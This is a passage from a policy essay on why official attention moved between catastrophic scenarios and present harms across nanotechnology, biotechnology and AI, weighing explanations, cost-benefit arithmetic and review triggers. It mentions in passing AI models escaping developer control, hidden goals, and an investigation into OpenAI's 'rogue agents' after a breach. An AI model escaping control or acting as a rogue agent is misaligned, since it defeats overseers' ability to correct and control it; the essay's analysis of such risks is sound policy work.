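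That is true of shares, but the conferences also grew, from 6,946 papers in 2020 to 20,160 in 2025. Even if the share of ethics papers had fallen from the top of its range to the bottom, their number would have doubled, from about 490 (7% of 6,946) to about 1,000 (5% of 20,160). Ethics research therefore grew even though it lost its lead. It might have grown faster if safety research had not grown, but that would be a forgone gain rather than displacement.

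Silva's results give less reason to hope that safety research will also address present harms. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none made it a central subject.

Company policies have a similar gap. According to Silva, developers' published frameworks for managing severe risks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most set no threshold at which discrimination would trigger safeguards. Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions. California now requires the largest developers to follow such frameworks, so the omission has some legal importance. But companies wrote the frameworks to deal with catastrophe and did not remove discrimination to make room for it. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to these companies.

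### Whether the talk serves the companies

Swoboda and colleagues tested the charge against the companies by asking whether each supposed benefit existed, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it distracted anyone from present harms.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But ChatGPT had appeared shortly beforehand and is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Technology executives had great influence over policy, but their companies' wealth would have given them that anyway. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, so advertising that a product could end humanity would be an odd way to avoid regulation.

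Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the paper is not neutral. Its evidence on this point is still persuasive, and the industry's opposition to California's SB 1047 supports it. If talk of catastrophe were mainly a way to avoid regulation, companies should have objected less to a bill based on catastrophic risks.

Companies also differ in what they want. OpenAI asked for licensing of frontier models in 2023, and a licence that only rich companies could afford would have protected it from smaller competitors. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, and Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, criticised the attention to extinction and wanted to talk about current problems. Executives can therefore have commercial reasons for making either argument, but those reasons are not evidence about whether catastrophe is likely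 or whether a particular harm is serious.

This matters for the last step of both arguments, the claim that the shift in attention is bad. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at practically zero will think any time spent on it is wasted, while someone who puts it at 10% will think a few roundtables are far too little. Better evidence about attention would not settle that disagreement.

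### Proposals to work on both

Many writers reject the choice between addressing present harms and addressing catastrophic risks. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, had shared a joint statement on AI's harms whose signers included Gebru and researchers at Google DeepMind. Nelson also cited a policy group that wanted urgent attention to both present harms and uncertain future hazards.

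AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. One advantage of this separation is that the two fields mostly do not compete for the same people's time. However, few researchers know enough about both to notice when one policy would serve the aims of each.

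Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that near-term and long-term concerns are connected because technology can show "strong path dependence" (quoted in Price), meaning that early decisions limit later ones. A system for reporting AI incidents would help with both, because an agency that learned to investigate wrongful arrests caused by face recognition would have investigators and legal powers ready if a model escaped its developer's control. The two concerns conflict over whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Outside researchers can examine an open model for bias, and small firms can use it without depending on a large company. But if somebody later discovers that the model can help make a weapon, the developer cannot recall the weights.

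Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggest a different approach, in which people agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) proposed outside audits and human oversight of critical decisions to reduce both present harms and the risk of catastrophe. Such an agreement can break down when people have to decide what the auditors will check. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data. Someone worried about discrimination might put this first, while someone worried about a model's hidden goals might think it useless and want the auditors to check something else.

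In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that present AI already contributes to catastrophic risk. A *risk factor* makes a catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond, without being a catastrophe itself. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could push governments to develop or use worse weapons. They argue that AI can also be a risk factor, by changing the balance of power among governments, companies and citizens. Rivalry over AI could make governments less willing to cooperate and more willing to neglect safety. Large technology companies can resist regulation, as Facebook did in 2021 when it restricted Australian news outlets during a dispute over a proposed law. AI surveillance also gives governments more power over their citizens.

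On this view, limits on police use of face recognition would protect people from surveillance now and make a permanent dictatorship harder to establish. Monitoring chatbots for users planning a biological attack might prevent mass deaths, but companies would have to read many private conversations, which would add to the surveillance that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen consider dangerous.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* AI catastrophe. In a decisive catastrophe, a very capable system overpowers humanity in a fairly sudden event. In an accumulative one, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption gradually weaken society until it collapses after a shock it could once have survived. If Kasirzadeh is right, some people working on present harms are also working on catastrophic risk.

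The problem with both accounts is that almost any harm can be described as a small contribution to collapse. Deepfakes might weaken trust in elections, and that might lead to war, but each step needs its own evidence. Without that evidence, the accumulative scenario is as speculative as a sudden takeover and gives no basis for deciding which present harms deserve priority.

Some precautions would be useful in either of Kasirzadeh's scenarios. If hospitals and power companies could still run without AI, an ordinary software failure would do less damage, a series of failures would be less likely to spread, and people could more easily shut down a system that had escaped control. Restricting frontier development to a few licensed companies is harder to judge. Inspectors could watch five laboratories for signs of a sudden takeover much more easily than five hundred, but licensing would also concentrate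 wealth and political influence in those companies.

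## What caused the shifts

Competition between extreme scenarios and present harms explains only a little of what happened to nanotechnology, recombinant DNA, synthetic biology and AI. The table lists six more promising explanations. If a technology's history contains the observation in the right-hand column, the explanation beside it is wrong for that technology.

| Explanation | What would refute it |
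|---|---|
| Feasibility: experts judged the scenario impossible or remote, so officials dropped it | Officials dropped it before experts had examined it, or while experts still took it seriously |
| Measurement: scientists could measure present harms, and existing law could cover them | Officials made rules for a harm nobody had measured and neglected one that somebody had |
| Reputation: scientists and funders disowned the frightening scenario to protect their field | Leading figures in the field publicised the scenario themselves |
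| Organised groups: campaigners took up one risk and not the other | A risk rose with no group behind it, or a strong campaign failed |
| Events: a striking event or demonstration moved attention | Attention moved without one |
| Company preferences: companies wanted rules on one risk more than on the other | Attention moved before companies took a position, or they took opposite ones |

### The timing of expert judgement

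Britain fits the feasibility explanation well. The Royal Society's working group considered grey goo before recommending that regulators work on nanoparticles. In the United States, however, Congress dropped the study of molecular manufacturing from its 2003 bill before any official body had examined the technology, and the later official review did not rule the technology out.

Expert judgement best explains the shift in recombinant DNA, because the NIH began to relax its rules substantially only after specialists in epidemic disease had assessed the standard laboratory bacterium. It explains the shift in AI least well, because governments turned to economic competition in 2025 without waiting for any expert body to rule out loss of control. In synthetic biology, experts still disagree about how much skill an attacker would need, so their judgement alone can't explain much.

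### Harms that fitted existing law

Toxicologists could test nanotubes, and regulators could already act on the results under existing chemical laws. But whether a law covered a product sometimes depended on how the product was marketed. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* describes a Samsung washing machine that released silver ions into the wash. The Environmental Protection Agency announced it could regulate the machine as a pesticide because Samsung claimed the ions killed bacteria. Samsung could have avoided the rule by changing its advertisements, without changing the machine.

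The ability to measure harms also explains little about when the shifts happened. Chemists could have tested their particles for toxicity years earlier, but Vicki Colvin said in 2002 that her team had been "stunned" to find no toxicology studies of synthetic nanomaterials in a field with more than 12,000 citations a year.

Biology counts against this explanation, since in 1976 the NIH wrote detailed rules to prevent a kind of epidemic that nobody had observed. The record for AI is mixed. American states passed dozens of laws on deepfakes, but their laws against algorithmic discrimination mostly failed, although researchers can measure discrimination and older statutes prohibit it. Legislators might see no need for a new law against a harm that is already illegal, in which case a good fit with existing law would keep that harm off the agenda.

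### How scientists drew the boundary

Scientists often protect their field's reputation by deciding what counts as science. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this *boundary-work* in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), defining it as crediting science with selected characteristics so that some other activity falls outside it. Scientists do this to claim authority over another profession's subject, to exclude rivals as amateurs or pseudoscientists, or to avoid outside control by placing the blame for bad consequences elsewhere. They choose different characteristics for different opponents. John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist and popular lecturer, stressed useful facts when competing with the Church and pure theory when competing with engineers.

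In nanotechnology, boundary-work mainly excluded Drexler, but the field still benefited from the excitement his ideas created. The New Atlantis observed in 2004 that when lawmakers discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential, they were thinking of molecular manufacturing. Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, argued that enthusiasts call a technology revolutionary to win money for it and familiar to answer questions about danger.

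In *Too Little, Too Late?*, Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) noticed that supporters of nanotechnology gave two answers to Bill Joy's proposal to give up some lines of research, both of which let the research continue. Some said that self-replicating machines were impossible, so there was nothing to worry about. Others said that nobody could stop the advance of knowledge, so people would have to learn to live with it. Bennett and Sarewitz suspected that chemistry alone did not explain how vigorously people attacked Joy and Drexler, and wrote that "because relinquishment is unthinkable, self-replication must be deemed impossible."

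They presented this as speculation. The Foresight Institute made a similar charge against Drexler's critic Richard Smalley, claiming that he dismissed Joy's concerns because he feared for government funding, but Drexler co-founded the institute. Even if the charge is true, Smalley could still have been right. Gieryn describes how anatomists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh kept George Combe out of lecture halls and a university chair. Combe claimed to read people's character from the bumps on their heads. The anatomists had careers to protect, but they were also right that the bumps don't reveal character.

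The press also helped draw the boundary. In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) argue that Drexler and Smalley used their exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* to mark off the field, while the magazine and others like it used the two men to turn a complicated set of uncertainties into two opposed positions. An official who read the exchange would have seen a choice between "possible" and "impossible". The National Research Council later concluded that nobody could reliably predict how well such machines would work, which fit neither position.

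Bennett and Sarewitz found that scholars of science and society showed almost no interest in nanotechnology during the 1990s, and began to study it only when federal money became available, from about 2001. Over the next four years the National Science Foundation spent about $10 million on the social implications of nanotechnology, less than 0.4% of the government's $2.7 billion spending on the field. The law required the Human Genome Project to spend 5% of its budget on such questions. With so few scholars involved, technologists, activists and novelists set the terms of the debate. Even if scholars had started earlier, grey goo might not have received more attention, because several of those who did study nanotechnology advised officials to avoid speculation.

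Concern for reputation cannot explain why nanoparticles gained attention, since it led nanotechnologists at Rice and elsewhere to try to quiet the toxicologists. It also poorly explains what happened in biology, where Berg's committee publicised the danger of its own field's experiments in 1974 and asked everyone to stop them. The biologists did protect their control over the rules by treating safety as a technical question and leaving weapons to diplomats.

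Gieryn describes a related argument from 1982, when a National Academy of Sciences panel opposed stricter controls on scientific communication that might help the Soviet military. The panel argued that basic university research gave the Soviets very little of military use, but also that American technology depended on such research. Both claims could be true, because basic knowledge can take years to become useful. The panel emphasised how far research was from practical use when opposing controls, but played this down when seeking funding.

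The heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which is nearly the opposite of what the reputation explanation predicts.

### Campaigners and events

By 2007 environmental groups, consumer groups and companies all wanted research on nanoparticle safety, according to The New Atlantis. Molecular manufacturing had much weaker support. The Foresight Institute had gone through three presidents in three years, and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology consisted of two people. This supports the idea that organised groups mattered, but a large coalition isn't always enough, since 111 organisations failed to get a moratorium on synthetic organisms in 2012.

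Sometimes one person caused a shift. The American nanotechnology Act of 2003 mentions artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity", and Bennett and Sarewitz trace that passage to the concerns of a single representative. Congress usually passes science bills only when nobody objects, so any member can threaten to hold one up.

Events explain the most about the shifts in biology. The demonstration in 1973 of an easy way to join DNA led to the pause of 1974, and the anthrax letters of 2001 led to new laws within months. The letters contained a natural strain, but the lasting worry was about engineered ones, so officials can take up a risk that the event itself did not demonstrate. Russia's admission in 1992 of the Soviet biological weapons programme was a more important revelation but had less effect, and did little to change what most biologists worked on.

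The evidence is harder to interpret for nanotechnology. Bennett and Sarewitz counted 183 mentions of nanotechnology in the popular press in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. Joy published his essay in 2000, but the government launched its research programme in the same year, and either could have caused the first jump. At least 37 science fiction novels about nanotechnology had appeared since 1985 without any comparable effect. No accident accompanied the turn to nanoparticles. Rip and van Amerom, in *Emerging De Facto Agendas Surrounding Nanotechnology*, attribute that turn to the Swiss Re report, which warned of future insurance claims.

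Official interest in AI rose in 2023 after ChatGPT, and again in 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos model and the breach at Hugging Face. The turn to competition in 2025 followed a change of government in Washington, although nothing had happened to suggest that AI was safer.

### Companies and money

The clearest example of company influence is the American nanotechnology bill, where a trade association had asked Senate staff to remove the feasibility study. Commercial pressure may also have helped relax the recombinant DNA rules sooner. In synthetic biology, officials worried about misuse before most DNA suppliers had taken a position, and manufacturers later supported compulsory screening.

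AI companies have far more money to spend on politics. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, an American watchdog. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same three months, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Much of the growth came too late to explain the shifts of 2023 and 2025, because the three companies in POGO's count have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. By then members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI bills, so the companies may have been reacting to the agenda as much as shaping it.

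Lobbying totals also don't show what the lobbyists asked for. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report. Yet the election money linked to the two companies went to opposing sides. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) traces who paid for the main campaigns. The table also includes the largest sources of charitable money, using figures from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which are often best guesses, and from the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

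| Aim | Main source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| One federal law in place of state AI laws | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman with Anna Brockman | $25 million from each investor and $25 million from the Brockmans |
| Binding rules for frontier companies | Anthropic | $40 million |
| Research and policy on AI safety | Coefficient Giving, a foundation funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | About $400 million in 2025 |
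| AI's effects on work, democracy, education, the arts and security | Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations | $500 million over five years |

Gage's figures show that super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections, spent $72.3 million on AI in the 2026 cycle. Of that, $27.9 million came from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that wanted more control over AI or the companies behind it. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group on AI safety and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The industry total may be too low, however. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the main industry network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations.

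The money had no simple effect on attention. The two largest networks spent $21.3 million for or against one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill as a New York legislator. Bores lost the primary but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". In November, the industry network lost all three competitive races it entered. Groups hostile to AI money targeted 11 candidates, and all 11 lost, though most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

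In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) described the industry's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. These campaigns, too, were not mainly about which risk deserved attention. A federal law that overrode the states could remove their rules on both deepfakes and catastrophe. Gage found that the AI ethics movement, which focuses on present harms, spent nothing on elections, yet most state AI laws concern present harms.

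Companies might instead influence officials by supplying the facts. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested one version of this idea on 2,664 public comments about AI sent to American agencies. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have cited more of it than other comments did. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture the process. But they counted citations, which do not measure influence, and companies can also make their case in private meetings.

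More charitable money goes to catastrophic risk than to present harms. Coefficient's estimated $400 million in one year is four times the $100 million a year that the ten Humanity AI foundations promised, although universities and governments also pay for research on present harms. The money for catastrophic risk did not prevent the turn to competition in 2025, but it did affect who was available when something went wrong. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations after the Hugging Face breach, and one of them, Redwood Research, had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient the previous November, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Much of the next round of funding may come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, so if those shares fell, the budget for examining the companies would probably fall too.

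### Results of the comparison

| Explanation | Nanotechnology | Recombinant DNA | Synthetic biology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Supports in Britain, against in the US | Supports | Unclear | Against |
| Measurement | Supports | Against | Against | Unclear |
| Reputation | Supports for grey goo's fall | Unclear | Against, since some researchers called for a halt to work on mirror life | Against |
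| Organised groups | Supports | Against, since scientists called the pause themselves | Unclear | Unclear |
| Events | Unclear for grey goo's rise, against for its fall | Supports for the pause, against for the relaxation | Supports | Supports for 2023 and 2026, against for 2025 |
| Company preferences | Supports in the US | Unclear | Against | Against for the choice of risk; supports for how strict the rules are |

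Events best explain why extreme scenarios rose on the agenda, but no single cause explains why they fell. Expert judgement mattered for grey goo in Britain, lobbying mattered in Congress, and evidence about bacteria mattered at the NIH. None of the six explanations covers the shift in 2025, when a new American administration had other priorities for AI.

### Precedents, insiders and security agencies

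People who warned of engineered pathogens could point to real pandemics and to the Soviet weapons programme, while nothing like grey goo had ever happened. Precedent probably helped keep officials' attention on biology, but it isn't essential. Nobody has made a mirror organism either, yet the American government stopped funding attempts to do so 19 months after scientists published their warning.

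Another difference is that Drexler disowned the grey goo scenario, while leading AI developers affirm theirs. This can explain only part of the shifts. Drexler kept warning that molecular factories could start an arms race, and officials ignored that as well. Governments lost interest in 2025 although the AI developers had not withdrawn their warnings, so a retraction cannot explain that shift.

Security agencies may matter more. They worked on the threats of biological weapons and hacking long before synthetic biology or AI made either easier, so they could treat the new risks as part of their existing work. With molecular manufacturing, they had nothing to inspect or intercept. In 2025 the renamed American AI institute continued to cover chemical weapons and cyberattacks but gave little attention to loss of control. An extreme scenario seems more likely to stay on the agenda after a change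 of government if it resembles a threat that some agency already handles. Even then the agency can miss the threat, as diplomats missed the Soviet biological weapons programme.

### What four cases cannot establish

Four cases are too few to rank six causes. If each cause is either present or absent, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. Several causes were also usually present together. In the American nanotechnology bill, for example, the trade association's interests and the chemists' concern for their reputation favored the same outcome.

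The cases are not independent either. Recombinant DNA and synthetic biology are the same field at different dates. Nanotechnologists feared a repeat of the fight over genetically modified crops, and the ETC Group campaigned on both nanomaterials and synthetic biology. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and Britain. All four technologies also had an extreme scenario that became famous. A study that included forgotten scenarios might find many striking events that caused no shift, which would weaken the best-supported explanation in the table.

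Comparing countries can help only if a suspected cause is missing from one of them. The comparison of Britain and the United States on recombinant DNA did not meet this condition. More direct evidence comes from people describing their own part in a decision, as the trade association's official did for the nanotechnology bill.

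## Sensible correction or neglect

A shift in official attention can have a bad cause and still be right. A trade association asked Senate staff to remove the American study of molecular manufacturing, but its motives don't show that the study would have been worth the money. Officials can also follow the best advice of their day and still leave people exposed to a danger.

### Judging the decision and judging the outcome

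The American response to swine flu in 1976 looks different depending on whether it is judged by what officials knew at the time or by what happened afterwards. That February, a new flu virus, which scientists thought resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, killed a soldier at an army base in New Jersey. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but no epidemic came. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, count the episode as a false alarm that led to some deaths and took resources away from other health risks.

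The programme was a mistake judged by its outcome, but making the vaccine was reasonable given what officials knew in the spring. They were slow to reconsider, however. No other outbreak had appeared by October, when vaccinations began, and they could have stored the vaccine and waited.

The fairest way to judge officials is by what they knew or could easily have found out. If only what they knew counted, an official could escape blame by not looking.

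### The case for correction

Defenders of a shift towards present harms usually begin by arguing that the evidence for the extreme scenario is weak. Nobody had built a self-replicating nanomachine in 2004, and nobody had seen an AI system escape human control in 2016. The objection is that evidence can be weak because nobody has looked for it, and Congress dropped the study that would have looked. Weak evidence also justifies less than people sometimes claim. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which discusses physics experiments, points out that a cost-benefit argument can show only that the benefits make a risk worth taking, never that the risk is negligible.

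Defenders add that officials could do nothing useful about the extreme scenario. In 2004, a safety inspector could hand out masks against nanotubes but had no grey goo to inspect. But officials can sometimes act against something that doesn't exist yet, as the American government did when it stopped funding attempts to create mirror organisms. They can also fund a search for countermeasures.

Present harms have real victims. This is a good reason to help them, mainly because officials can be fairly sure that the help will reach someone. A person who dies in a pandemic in 2040 will be just as real. The date matters only because it makes the benefit of acting now less certain, and because people may have better defences by then.

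The last argument is that work on present harms provides laboratories, inspectors and legal powers that officials can reuse if the extreme scenario becomes more plausible. Some of these are easier to reuse than others. An agency can use the power to demand a company's records for many purposes, but a chemical law that applies only from one tonne a year is nearly useless against a machine that copies itself.

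### The case for neglect

People who call the shifts neglect start from the size of the possible loss. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies much more spending on catastrophic risks, even without giving extra weight to distant generations. Shulman was an adviser to the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funds such work.

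*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a government that puts the chance of AI doom at only 1% and finds that it would still pay at least 10% of all consumption every year to avoid it. But the payment in the model guarantees a good outcome, which no available measure can do. The result is therefore an estimate of what a solution would be worth, and is little help in deciding how much to spend on measures that might not work.

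The value placed on a life also matters enormously. Richard Posner used $50,000 per life for extinction risks, partly because he thought people cared disproportionately less about very small probabilities. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), on the legal dispute over particle accelerators, restored a standard value of $5 million and found that the analysis looked extremely unfavourable for the accelerators. Raising the value 100-fold cuts the probability at which a precaution pays for itself by the same factor. For a $1 million study with a 1% chance of preventing extinction, the threshold falls from about 1 in 6 million to about 1 in 600 million, so low that nearly all invented disasters would meet it.

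Warning may also come too late, as Wiener said of catastrophes from which nobody can learn by trial and error. But officials who act before any warning may prepare for the wrong thing. Rules written in 2016 for the AI systems of the time, many of which learned to play games, might have been a poor fit for chatbots.

The absence of a disaster also proves little. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, the probability of twenty years without one is about 82%. If the annual chance is 1 in 10,000, the probability is 99.8%. Twenty years without a disaster therefore hardly distinguish a serious danger from a remote one. They are better evidence when people have been running the risk constantly, as with the hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments. For molecular manufacturing, the lack of a disaster mostly shows that nobody has built the machine.

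Some defenders of early action also cite the record of false alarms. Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation and found only four that qualified: swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the underlying study had labelled highly uncertain risks as "real", for example by treating deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. If all the unsettled cases proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 33.

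Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if officials had regulated the suspected danger, so grey goo would not have qualified. Their result is evidence against the claim that regulators constantly regulate imaginary hazards, but it doesn't show how often extreme scenarios turn out to be impossible.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a government can assign one more unit of effort, such as a small team for a year. The team could prevent one death a year from a present harm, or it could reduce the yearly probability of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people from *p* to 0.9999*p*. These numbers are invented.

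The average number of deaths the catastrophe work prevents each year is

(*p* ÷ 10,000) × 100,000,000 = 10,000*p*.

This equals one death when *p* is 1 in 10,000, so the unit does more good against the catastrophe than against the present harm only if *p* is higher than that.

| Assumption about the catastrophe | Deaths prevented a year, on average |
|---|---|
| *p* is 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| *p* is 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
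| *p* is 1 in 1 million | 0.01 |
| *p* is 1 in 1,000, but the measure has only a 1% chance of working | 0.1 |
| *p* is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1 million | 5 |

If nobody knows a measure that would work, the unit prevents no deaths, however many people the catastrophe would kill. The money might still pay for research into possible measures, but the government would have to judge that research by how likely it is to succeed.

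When experts disagree about the probability, the higher estimates largely determine the average. In the last row, half the experts are alarmed and half are not, and the average is close to half the alarmed figure. An official would need only about 10% confidence in the alarmed experts to prefer the catastrophe work. But averaging this way also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the official gave 1% weight to a claim that *p* was 1 in 10, the estimate would rise by 10 deaths a year. Officials therefore need to know the reasons behind an estimate as well as the number.

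Sometimes the disagreement doesn't change the decision. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimated that science as a whole would do more harm than good if misused biology killed more than an average of 0.16% of humanity every year, equivalent to half of humanity once every 320 years. Forecasts by specialists implied 0.0385%, and those by people with strong forecasting records implied 0.0021%. The two differ by a factor of 18, but both are below the threshold, so neither would justify halting science. The specialists' forecast still reduced the estimated benefits of science by about 28%, which is a strong reason to make biology safer.

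The invented comparison is also about adding one unit, and the first few people working on a problem often achieve more than the last few added. An agency with a thousand toxicologists might reasonably assign one person to an extreme scenario it considers very unlikely. Someone could still object that the present-harm unit saves a life every year, while the catastrophe unit will almost certainly save nobody. That objection expresses a moral preference for reliable results, which can't be refuted with arithmetic.

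A watch costs much less than prevention. If *p* is 1 in 1 million, direct prevention is a hundred times worse than work on the present harm, but the catastrophe still kills 100 people a year on average. A watch that costs a tenth of a unit has to save 0.1 lives a year to be as good a use of money as work on the present harm, so it needs only a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading people to prevent the catastrophe. This leaves out the cost of acting on the warning, and a watch is worthless if there are no signs before the catastrophe. But when a danger would take years to build and would leave visible signs, a government can sensibly pay for a watch even if it refuses to pay for prevention.

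### Three questions

The arguments and the arithmetic suggest three questions to ask about any decision to set an extreme scenario aside:

1. Did officials judge the scenario on evidence, in a way that new evidence could change?
2. Did someone keep watching, with a review trigger?
3. Do the rules for present harms also reduce the extreme risk?

A shift away from a catastrophic risk was a sensible correction if officials weighed the evidence and kept someone watching the risk. If they weighed the evidence but left nobody watching, they were right to lower the risk's priority but wrong to abandon it. If they never weighed the evidence, they neglected the risk even if it later proves imaginary, because they were right only by luck. Rules for present harms can make up for some of what is missing where they also cover the catastrophic risk.

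The questions also provide the stopping rule that Price's principle lacks. Officials can stop most work on a scenario as long as they say what would make them start again.

### Whether review triggers work

Governments often promise to reconsider decisions but seldom do. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, collected 32 American initiatives for revising existing rules. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that agencies had kept any of them. Some other agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence. The highway safety agency published studies of how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used them to adjust a rule.

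Only five of the 32 both gathered new evidence and used it to reconsider the rules. The most developed was for air pollution. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its health standards every five years, but the agency repeatedly missed the deadline, and several reviews began only after opponents sued. The reviews still changed what the agency regulated. It first limited all airborne particles, then concentrated on those under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5, as studies showed that smaller particles did more harm.

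Air safety investigations start after an event instead of on a set date. The National Transportation Safety Board sends investigators to every civil aviation accident and also studies near misses. It had made more than 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities had adopted over 80% of them. Where the first accident could be a catastrophe, near misses can trigger investigations instead.

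In all five programmes, the people who assessed the evidence worked separately from those who decided whether to change the rule. McCray and colleagues found that pressure for such reviews generally came from outside the agencies, often from Congress. In the two programmes that set nutrition standards, regular reviews became occasional when government funding declined. A scheduled review also gives scientists and funders a reason to produce the evidence in time for it.

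The survey was informal, and five successes can't prove which features made them work. All five reviewed existing standards, so somebody had a reason to complain if a review was late. When officials set a risk aside without making a rule, there may be no company or victim to sue them. A trigger for reviewing such a risk probably needs more protection than one for air pollution, such as a date in law and a named body with its own budget.

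Horizon scanning is the usual way to watch for problems that have no rules yet. Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, checked 15 topics that a scan of conservation issues had identified in 2009. Five, including microplastic pollution, had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. That is an impressive record, although Sutherland also runs the scans and the check did not cover important issues that the scan had missed. The problems were also fairly likely ones. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, people who scan competently for it will have nothing to report in 999 decades out of 1,000, and their funders may conclude that they have failed.

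Such a watch can be very cheap. The Applied Ecologist's Blog's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019) gives the scan's annual budget as £9,000, which presumably excludes the panel scientists' salaries. The organisers found that specific issues, such as lionfish invading the Atlantic, worked better than vague ones. The same is probably true of triggers. An official could check for "a machine that makes one of its own working parts" more easily than for "significant progress in nanotechnology".

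Noticing a problem doesn't ensure that anyone works on it. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* found that some questions experts considered highly relevant had attracted few research reviews in a decade. Horizon scans can also repeat what specialists already know. For *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2026), a panel of 26 people reduced 96 issues to 15, including the unknown effects of mirror biomolecules. Biologists had published their warning about mirror bacteria more than a year earlier.

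Review triggers can therefore work, but a promise to look again usually isn't enough. In the cases below, a plan to keep watch counts fully only if someone had the duty and the means to carry it out.

### The verdicts

| Decision | Judged on evidence open to revision? | Someone watching, with a trigger? | Did rules for present harms help? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting aside accidental grey goo, 2004 | Yes | No | No | Sensible correction of priorities, but no watch |
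| Setting aside molecular manufacturing, 2003–2006 | No in 2003, yes in 2006 | No | Hardly | Mild neglect |
| Leaving weapons out at Asilomar, 1975 | No | No | Slightly | Sensible limit for a conference, neglect by governments |
| Giving extreme AI scenarios low priority before 2023 | Yes in the US | Only on paper | Slightly | Sensible priority, but too weak a watch |
| Turning to competition in AI, 2025 | No | Mostly for misuse, barely for loss of control | Little | Neglect, limited by the watch that survived |

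The Royal Society's working group had good reasons to turn officials' attention from runaway replicators ("grey goo") to nanoparticles. Even supporters of molecular manufacturing thought a grey goo accident very unlikely, and factories were already making nanotubes.

The best argument that this was neglect is that the group relied on what engineers intended in 2004. Someone might later build a replicator on purpose, which Drexler thought was physically possible. The criticism is fair, but that person would first need very advanced molecular machinery. Monitoring molecular manufacturing would probably have covered both dangers, so grey goo did not need separate monitoring.

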